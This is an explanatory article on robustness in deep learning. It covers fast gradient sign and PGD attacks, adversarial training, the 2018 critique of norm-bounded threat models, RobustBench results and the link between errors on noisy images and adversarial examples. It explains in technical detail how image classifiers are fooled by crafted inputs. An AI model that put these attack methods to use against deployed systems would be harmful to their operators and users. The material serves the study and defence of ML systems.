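# Adversarial and non-adversarial robustness in deep learning, and the calls to widen the research agenda

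## What adversarial and non-adversarial robustness mean

Robustness in machine learning is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. Adversarial robustness is how well it performs when someone chooses the inputs to make it fail, such as a spammer who rewords an email until it gets past the filter. Non-adversarial robustness is how well it performs under changes that nobody chose for that purpose, such as a hospital's new scanner or snow on a road sign. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has trouble with both. Most of the early work on attacks against deep networks dealt with one narrow case, in which an attacker slightly alters a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it.

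A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. Its output depends on its parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts to reduce the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is, and it falls as the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a higher probability. The test error is the share of wrong answers the trained classifier gives on labelled examples that were not used in training.

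Test error predicts a model's later error rate only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the test examples and are independent of one another. Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), points out that an attacker breaks both conditions by sending unusual inputs and by sending the same input repeatedly. For example, if a spammer finds a message that gets through a filter with a test error of 0.1% and keeps sending it, the filter is wrong every time.

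### Three expected losses

Ordinary training aims for a low expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}[L(\theta,x,y)]$, where $p$ is the distribution that the training and test examples come from. Robustness research alters this expression in more than one way.

Suppose that an adversary may add a perturbation $\delta$ to each input, taken from a set $S$ of permitted perturbations. The expected loss under the worst perturbation is

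$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each randomly drawn example, the adversary uses its knowledge of the example and the model to pick the $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), put this expression at the centre of their work and traced formulas of its type back to Abraham Wald's papers on statistical decisions, the earliest from 1939. They valued it because it provides a guarantee. If the loss is small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack that stays within $S$ will fool the model.

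Now suppose that nobody interferes, but the model goes to work somewhere new, where inputs follow another distribution $q$. The expected loss there is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The difference between $p$ and $q$ is a distribution shift. Factors such as the camera, the season or the patient population determine the input, regardless of where the model is weak. An input that the model handles badly counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

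Often the designer does not know which $q$ the model will meet, and can only list a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidates, say one for each hospital that might buy the system. The worst expected loss over the family is

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The maximum here is taken over hospitals, while patients are drawn at random within each hospital. It may represent a real opponent who can steer the model into a bad environment, or just a designer's caution.

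These measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model misreads 2% of scans at hospital A, where its training data came from, 12% at hospital B and 30% at hospital C, and each error counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss on the shifted distribution B is 0.12, and the worst expected loss over the family of all three hospitals is 0.30. The expected loss under the worst perturbation could be 1.00 even at hospital A, if every scan there has some permitted change that makes the model misread it.

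The worst-case loss over a family of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ includes the losses above as special cases. If the family has a single member $q$, the worst-case loss is the plain loss under a shift. If the family holds every distribution one can make by moving examples from $p$ within $S$, it is the loss under the worst perturbation, because the worst distribution moves each example to its worst place. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), Robey proves a similar result, that under mild technical conditions one can replace the maximum over single perturbations with a maximum over probability distributions of perturbations. Whether a problem is adversarial therefore depends on what $S$, $q$ or $\mathcal{Q}$ stands for in the world, not on the formulas.

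### How to measure a perturbation

Most papers define $S$ by size. They allow every $\delta$ whose norm is at most a fixed bound $\varepsilon$, and the usual norms are these:

- $\ell_0$ counts the entries of $\delta$ that are not zero. A bound on it lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}$. A bound on it limits the total change, which the attacker may spread out or concentrate.
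- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single entry, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. A bound on it lets the attacker change every pixel, each by no more than $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow bounds the change by $\varepsilon$ so that attacked images don't need new labels. He calls it a common misconception that $\varepsilon$ is small so that people won't notice the change. Scoring a classifier on an attacked image requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn one object into another, the attacked image has the same label as the original. On this view, $\varepsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the true class.

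The same concern guides the choice of norm. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images with pixel values from 0 to 1 (he left out the 1s, since many look like 7s). Under $\ell_2$, the closest two digits with different labels are a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel does not turn a 4 into another digit, yet its $\ell_2$ size is 4.8. An $\ell_2$ bound loose enough to allow that noise would also allow a 4 to be changed into a 9. Under $\ell_\infty$, the noise has size 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a bound can allow the noise without allowing one digit to be changed into another. He adds that this argument applies to images. For malware, one would want changes to the code that preserve what the program does, and norms on pixel values are no use for that.

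### Why a tiny change can do so much

A linear classifier might have 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image. Each input has a weight of +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "dog" if the total is positive. For one image, the total is 200.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with weight +1 by 0.03 and raises every input with weight −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.03, so 10,000 changes lower it by 300, to −100, and the label flips. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel has changed by about 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file.

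If a coin toss decides the direction for each input instead, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about $0.03\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=3$. The score ends up near 197 or 203. Flipping the label would require moving the score by 200, which has a probability below one in $10^{900}$.

Yet the two perturbations are the same size and differ only in direction. Both change all 10,000 inputs, with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 3. The gap between their effects grows with the number of inputs $n$, since the worst direction moves the score by $\varepsilon n$ and a random one by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The effect of a systematic change in the world is usually closer to that of the coin tosses than to that of the attack. For example, if the whole image gets brighter by 0.03, and 5,100 weights are positive and 4,900 negative, the score moves by 6.

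Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With $n$ inputs and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the score can change by $\varepsilon m n$. They also claimed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. This claim is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of its premise, that a network is linear in the region around an input. An ordinary input and its attacked version lay in different linear regions, and the networks crossed between linear regions more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example is a sound explanation of why direction matters so much in high dimensions, but a weaker one of what happens inside a deep network.

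### Gradient attacks and what the attacker knows

In a deep network no list of weights gives the worst direction outright, but the gradient gives a local estimate of it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per input, for how fast the loss rises as that input rises. The method that trains the network computes it cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to take its sign and make a single step of full size:

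$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for a linear model. On a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, it raised the error from 1.6% to 99% with $\varepsilon=0.25$. With the same $\varepsilon$, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

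Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of a single large one. After each step it checks whether the image has left the permitted set, and if so moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Nothing guarantees that PGD finds the worst perturbation, since the loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues studied how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, and they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. This is experimental evidence and falls short of proof. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound, which a cleverer attack can lower. (Certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the prediction, escapes this problem, though only for the bound it states.)

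All of this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients. How reasonable that is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. A black-box attacker nominally has none of them and can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker really knows so little. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

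A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute model, attacking it, and sending the resulting images to the real target. This works because an image that fools one network often fools another, but it works less well than direct access. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The classifier kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack computed on its own gradients, and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

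Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, and Goodfellow explains this choice in terms of who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Researchers had failed to solve the version of the problem in which the defender commits first and the attacker can tailor an attack to the finished defence.

### Adversarial training

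The best-known defence trains the model on attacked versions of its training examples. In the notation above, it looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the expected loss under the worst perturbation. Each round has an inner step, which generates new attacked examples against the current model, and an outer step, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues used fast gradient sign attacks in the inner step, which cut their digit classifier's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control, training on random changes of the same size per pixel left the error at 86.2%, consistent with the coin-toss arithmetic. However, stronger attacks with more steps broke models trained with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues got better results by using PGD in the inner step. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, their model kept 89.3% accuracy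 under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, it kept 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory". The hardened CIFAR-10 model was also less accurate on clean images, scoring 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The term "adversarial example" dates from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for tiny perturbations that would raise a network's error, and found some that changed its answer but that people couldn't see. A year later, the fast gradient sign method made such images quick to produce. Security researchers had studied similar attacks earlier. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen word changes could defeat a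 linear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), had already used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, including neural networks. They also limited how far an attacker could change the original input, but their limit represented the attacker's effort or cost, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. According to Goodfellow, the limit in image research is meant to keep the image's true label the same, and it isn't tied to the attacker's effort.

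The 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy defined adversarial examples as dataset examples with small, intentionally worst-case perturbations, and that usage spread. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), a security paper, still required an adversarial example to be "very similar" to an input that the model classifies correctly. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, separates "unrestricted" adversarial examples from "conventional" ones, which suggests that the narrow definition was well established by then.

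By 2018, Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial example", preferred a broader definition, under which it is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker doesn't have to start from a clean image or keep the change small. An answer counts as an error if it is incorrect, even if people would also get it wrong. An input still counts as adversarial if it fails to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. His example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He counts it because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture by accident, the same mistake would be an ordinary failure on unusual data. The broad definition is better for thinking about security, since real attackers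 have no reason to stay within a norm bound, but it means that you can't identify an adversarial example just by looking at it.

### Attackers and worst cases

Arguments about robustness tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether an attacker caused the failure. The second is whether the score describes the worst input in some set or the average over inputs that occur in practice. Researchers often use worst-case scores for attacks and averages for natural conditions such as weather, but they can use either measure for both.

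A spam filter's error rate on last month's spam is an average, even though every message came from an attacker. Goodfellow does a similar calculation for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He compares an undefended classifier with one that resists attacks better but does worse on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, the defended classifier becomes the better choice once attacked images make up about 7.1% of what it sees. Below that share, the undefended classifier is the better choice, even though it does worse in the worst case. A stronger attack than the one he assumed would change the 7.1% figure.

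Worst-case testing can be useful even without an adversary. An engineer might test a landing system against the worst weather on record because one failure is too many, or because nobody can say how likely such a storm is. Small perturbations can serve the same purpose. Mądry and colleagues observe that, apart from security, such perturbations show that networks do not learn the underlying concepts in a robust way. A paper that reports accuracy under the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation has measured a worst case, but showing that anyone would mount that attack requires separate evidence.

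## The 2018 critique of defences against small perturbations

By the summer of 2018 researchers had proposed dozens of defences against small perturbations, and many of them presented their work as a contribution to security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would be limited to such small changes, and couldn't find one. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy had helped make small perturbations a problem that researchers could measure.

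The 2018 critique applies to papers that claim to make systems more secure by reducing the errors a model makes when an input it handles correctly is given the worst possible small change. It does not apply to older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, or to work that studies small perturbations for reasons other than security, such as learning how networks generalise.

### Five action spaces

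Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game with rules. The rules state whether the attacker wants one particular error (a targeted attack) or any error at all (an untargeted one), what the attacker knows, who moves first and whether the game repeats. Most of the paper concerns a further rule, the action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker can submit. It depends on whether the attacker has to start from a given input, and on what has to stay the same. They distinguish five action spaces:

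- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker gets a randomly drawn input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect by comparing it with the original. This is the case for which they found no convincing scenario.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again has to work with a given input, but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that looks for copyrighted footage. The viewers want this particular fight, but they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border.
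- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may build anything from scratch, provided that it seems genuine to a person. An example is a voicemail that sounds innocent to the people in the room but makes a voice assistant unlock the security system.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer's email has to advertise the product, and malware has to run, but neither has to resemble any earlier email or program.
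- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition whatever might unlock it, since nobody else is watching.

The paper calls its scenarios sketches, and some are less plausible than others. The voice assistant example works only if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud and someone whose suspicion matters is in the room. If the room is empty, the attacker can play any noise, so the attack is unconstrained. Other scenarios already happen. People who pirate video crop it or film it off a television screen, and spammers compose images from scratch to get past filters.

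In many of these cases an attacker would benefit from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works can try a visible one or start from a different input, and a defence against invisible changes alone does nothing about either. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one realistic example. They don't rule out that some system could face an attacker who needs indistinguishability, and a single good counterexample would answer them on this point.

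### The standard rules

Few of the defence papers stated their rules in full, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from the experiments. They found what they call the standard rules in well over fifty papers. Under these rules, the defender first commits to a model. The attacker then receives an input drawn at random from the data distribution, adds a perturbation whose $\ell_p$ norm (such as $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$) is at most $\varepsilon$, and wins if the model makes a mistake. The usual score is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under whatever attack the researchers ran.

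Of the five action spaces, indistinguishable perturbation fits these rules best, but still poorly. An $\ell_p$ norm combines changes in individual pixel values, which is not how people compare images. If a white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall on a small black image moves one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice, but 20 pixels change from black to white and 20 from white to black. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible value. The $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$, more than twice the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow measured between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. A bound loose enough to allow the shift would also let an attacker turn one digit into another.

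Gilmer and colleagues use the one-pixel shift to show that a change can be subtle to people but large in every $\ell_p$ norm. Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't fix this, because images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. Whether someone notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious.

This part of the critique applies to papers that use a small norm as a stand-in for stealth and then claim a gain in security. It doesn't challenge Goodfellow's own reason for using norms, which was to keep the true label fixed.

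### Knocking over the stop sign

The most common motivating example in these papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to be subtle. They could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, in any light and from any angle. Wind already blows stop signs down, and some junctions that should have one don't, so designers have to make self-driving cars safe without a readable sign anyway. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well is not obviously an improvement.

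The paper treats other popular examples in the same way. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs. A clear spray designed to overexpose the plate is a better choice because it is meant to defeat human reviewers too. Someone might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum, but any bank teller who looked at the image would see the mismatch, and an ordinary forgery could well work better. In each case, the paper compares the perturbation with the easiest way of getting the same result. This is sensible, but the attackers are imagined, and the estimates of what each attack would require are educated guesses.

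The easiest attack that Gilmer and colleagues consider is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs and waits for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, since each made some errors on its test set, and many made more errors than an undefended model. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, makes more than twice as many mistakes on clean images as an ordinarily trained network of the same kind. Gilmer and colleagues also collected examples from Twitter of people who had fooled a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume all fooled it.

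Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here, and the paper gives him his own subsection. They argue that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replies that volume is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, and these points take up no volume, yet the attack finds an error nearly every time on an undefended network. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and transferable to other models. By that standard, vulnerability to a predictable perturbation can be a worse flaw than a larger number of scattered mistakes. He would weigh robustness against clean accuracy according to how often an attacker is likely to be present, as in his ImageNet calculation, but the standard rules don't provide an estimate of that.

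In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested how far success under the standard rules carries over to a more realistic attacker. They used the best MNIST defence at the time, that of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3. The attacker only had to keep the digit readable, so they marked as foreground every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and let the attack change the other pixels in any way. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which draws a line across the image in a random direction, needs only the model's predictions, and half the time it found an error within about six tries.

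The authors weren't surprised by this, since nobody had trained the model to ignore such changes. But they had chosen the tightest constraint for which they could imagine a real attacker, and the leading defence still gave no protection.

### Hardness inversion

Scores under the standard rules were often wrong, even as measures of robustness to small perturbations. Finding a network's exact accuracy under the worst $\ell_p$ perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Researchers therefore rely on attacks that may miss the worst perturbation. By mid-2018, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had together shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than reported.

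Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign for such mistakes, which they call hardness inversion: a defence scores better against a stronger attacker. Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 40% against a black-box attacker. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and could simply run the same attack. The true white-box accuracy therefore can't be above 40%, and the white-box attack must have missed errors that the black-box attack found.

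The same logic applies if a defence does better against untargeted attacks than targeted ones. Anyone who can get a cat labelled as a dog can also get it labelled as something other than a cat. Hardness inversion therefore proves that an evaluation is incomplete, but an evaluation without it may also be incomplete, because all the attacks in a paper may be weak.

### What the critics recommended

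Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to choose between two honest descriptions of their work. Those who want to improve security should start from at least one real system, specify what its attackers can do, and justify any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. As a good example, they cite Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who studied spammers' misspellings of telltale words and built a filter to handle them. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it addressed a tactic spammers were using.

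Securing a system may not involve the classifier. A voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command. The iPhone's face recognition uses a depth map and a heat map as well as a photograph, which rules out some attacks that would work if it used only the photograph.

For testing, they suggest assembling families of changes that preserve content and keeping some out of training, to stand in for attacks nobody has thought of yet. They don't expect this to stop an intelligent adversary, but they consider it more reliable than another attempt to measure the worst case.

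Researchers who still want to study small perturbations could present the work as machine learning and drop the claim about security. The paper treats this as a reasonable option. The 2013 discovery of adversarial perturbations was not motivated by security, and an error is still worth fixing if an attacker finds it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm-bounded version as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 that hadn't happened. The best defences were trained directly on the quantity being measured, and the gains didn't appear to extend to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that studying small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and that it may help security later.

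### The replies

Gauthier otherwise endorses the critique in a foldl.me blog commentary, *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, but doubts that anyone can write down the more realistic rules. A change to an image preserves its content if an outside observer who knows the task would still put it in the same class. Specifying every such change requires knowing which images that observer treats as equivalent. Gauthier asks whether this is any easier than working out how the observer recognises objects. If it isn't, specifying the right set of perturbations is as hard as learning the task.

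The difficulty is real for images, and Gilmer and colleagues partly concede it, noting that some of the best automatic measures of whether two images have similar content rely on deep networks, which are themselves under test. But the objection applies mainly to worst-case guarantees, which must cover every change that preserves content. To show that a defence fails, a tester needs only a few changes that clearly preserve content, such as a line drawn across a digit. The check is easier in other fields, such as malware detection, where a tester can run an altered program to see whether it still works.

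Gauthier also points out that if "adversarial example" comes to mean any input that the system gets wrong, resisting attacks becomes harder to distinguish from generalising well. The test set attack shows this problem, because the attacker submits ordinary images that the system misclassifies.

Other researchers defended the narrow problem itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Nicholas Carlini and a large group of co-authors, gives reasons for studying worst cases even when there is no realistic attacker. In late 2020, the home page of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, listed six areas in which $\ell_p$ robustness had proved interesting (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*). Security was only one of them, and the others included making networks easier to interpret and giving them features that transfer better to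 new tasks. These are good reasons to train robust models, but each benefit has to be measured separately, because a model's place on the leaderboard doesn't measure it.

A more direct defence of the narrow problem is that researchers can score it, and that failure on an easy problem bodes ill for harder ones. The point about failure has a simple mathematical core. If every perturbation in $S$ also belongs to a larger set $S'$, then

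$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S'} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

An attacker who may make any content-preserving change can choose a tiny one. A model that fails against tiny changes will therefore also fail against this attacker, as long as the tiny changes preserve content and the attacker is equally well informed. But a model can resist every change in $S$ and still fail on $S'$, as the MNIST classifier did when the attack moved to the background.

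Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) make the argument less formally in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They worry that if nobody can build a strong defence for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

### Thirteen more broken defences

Early evidence went against the claim that researchers can measure performance on the narrow problem. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reports that he, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry spent two months attacking thirteen defences from the previous two years and broke all of them. He had expected to find undeniable improvement since 2018, and in one respect he did, since all but three of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the particular defence in mind. But the attacks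 were too weak, and the defences failed in the same way as before. Many of them only made the gradient hard to follow, even though their papers argued at length that this did not explain their apparent robustness.

The attackers chose the thirteen papers because they looked interesting, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole field. Carlini's explanation for the failures is nonetheless plausible. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to try to break it, because succeeding would make the paper unpublishable. Each big machine-learning conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Carlini also complains that reviewers favoured defences that claimed to work against every kind of attacker, and rejected good papers with a more limited threat model. Gilmer and colleagues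 had asked for that kind of limited, well-motivated paper.

RobustBench was meant to correct problems with how defences were scored. It runs every model against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, only some of which use gradients. It accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, because a fixed set of attacks can't overcome every trick a defence might use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale as the benchmark's most commonly reported task.

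On the late-2020 leaderboard for this contest, four defences kept less than 1.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 0% of an undefended network, and two of them had appeared at major conferences. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' method, adversarial training, kept 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported in 2017. With a common test, other researchers could see that adversarial training had held up and could build on it. The top entry scored 65.87%.

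### The best score and the human comparison

Progress since then has been steady but slow. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of 98 models listed on RobustBench for this contest, reports a top score of 75.28%, for MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, possibly because it relies on an older copy of the leaderboard. In either case, the best defence misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images, on a dataset of tiny photographs with ten classes.

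A score of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what people would score. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their own best model had got wrong. If we assume that people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy is 90.46%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three researchers. It also doesn't show how people would do on images designed to fool them, since the attack targeted the network.

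More surprisingly, the attack had often changed what the picture showed. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original object with any confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer. The bound of 8 was supposed to be small enough to preserve the true label, but it was too large for about 7% of the 10,000 test images. Gauthier's problem therefore affects the norm bound as well. The norm is easy to write down, but it doesn't quite match the set of changes that preserve content, and the mismatch starts to show when a model is strong enough to be hard to attack.

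However, the invalid images account for only some of the model's failures. Removing them raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated what it would take to close the gap with human performance. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the results and extrapolated. Robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, and reaching the human level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude may well be wrong about the details, but it suggests that larger versions of the same method won't solve the problem and that the remaining gap reflects something current networks lack.

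The record therefore supports part of the case for the narrow problem. Researchers learned to measure progress on it, though only after years of false results, and their measurements exposed a weakness that more computing power has not removed. But a model that scores well under one norm can do badly under another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences under several norms. The defence that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ kept 66.5% accuracy at the usual bound. The same model kept only 9.1% under an $\ell_1$ bound, which limits the sum of all the changes and so lets an attacker concentrate them in a few pixels. The tests used 1,000 images for each model and did not include the two highest scorers on RobustBench, but the drop is far too large to attribute to the sample.

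The loss of clean accuracy that Gilmer and colleagues complained about has also persisted. On average, the 98 models in Bunzel's analysis are 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. MeanSparse, the most robust model, does better than most, with 93.6% on clean images, but the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. An attacker who submitted only unaltered images would therefore find about thirteen times as many mistakes in MeanSparse as in that classifier.

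## The 2019 argument that adversarial errors and noise errors are one problem

Image classifiers make mistakes on grainy photographs as well as on photographs that an attacker has altered. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that the mistakes on grainy images are a reason to expect attacks to succeed. Most researchers had been puzzled that tiny alterations could fool a classifier, though its mistakes on grainy images did not surprise them. Justin Gilmer had led the 2018 critique, and his co-author Nicholas Carlini had helped to break many of the defences it discussed.

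They reasoned that if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes on images with heavy random noise, it probably also makes a mistake on some image very close to the clean original. Research on attacks and research on natural degradation would then address the same problem.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a model classifies an image $x_0$ correctly, and we add Gaussian noise $\delta$, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. We assume the noise leaves the right answer unchanged. Let $E$ be the error set, all the inputs the model gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the probability that the noisy image $x_0+\delta$ is in $E$.

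A linear model has a flat decision boundary, so $E$ is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a plane. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the plane, and $u$ the direction that leads straight to it, as a vector of length 1. The noisy image crosses the plane exactly when the noise moves it by more than $d$ in the direction $u$. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this movement, $u\cdot\delta$, is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, no matter how many pixels there are. Therefore

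$$\mu=\Pr(u\cdot\delta>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For error rates under one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative and the distance comes out positive.

The number of pixel values $n$ no longer appears in the formula, but it still determines the length of the noise vector, about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 39. If the model errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is $0.1\times2.33=0.23$ away from the photograph, and a typical noisy copy is about 170 times farther away.

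Improving the model's accuracy in noise hardly moves the nearest error farther away. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to that error only from 0.23 to 0.48. A distance of 1 would require an error rate of about one in $10^{23}$.

As with the linear dog classifier, the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

### Error sets of any shape

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula need not hold for them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, covers error sets of any shape. If noisy copies of an image land in $E$ with probability $\mu<\tfrac12$, then for every distance $r\ge0$

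$$\Pr\big(\text{a noisy copy lies within } r \text{ of } E\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. So if any model errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

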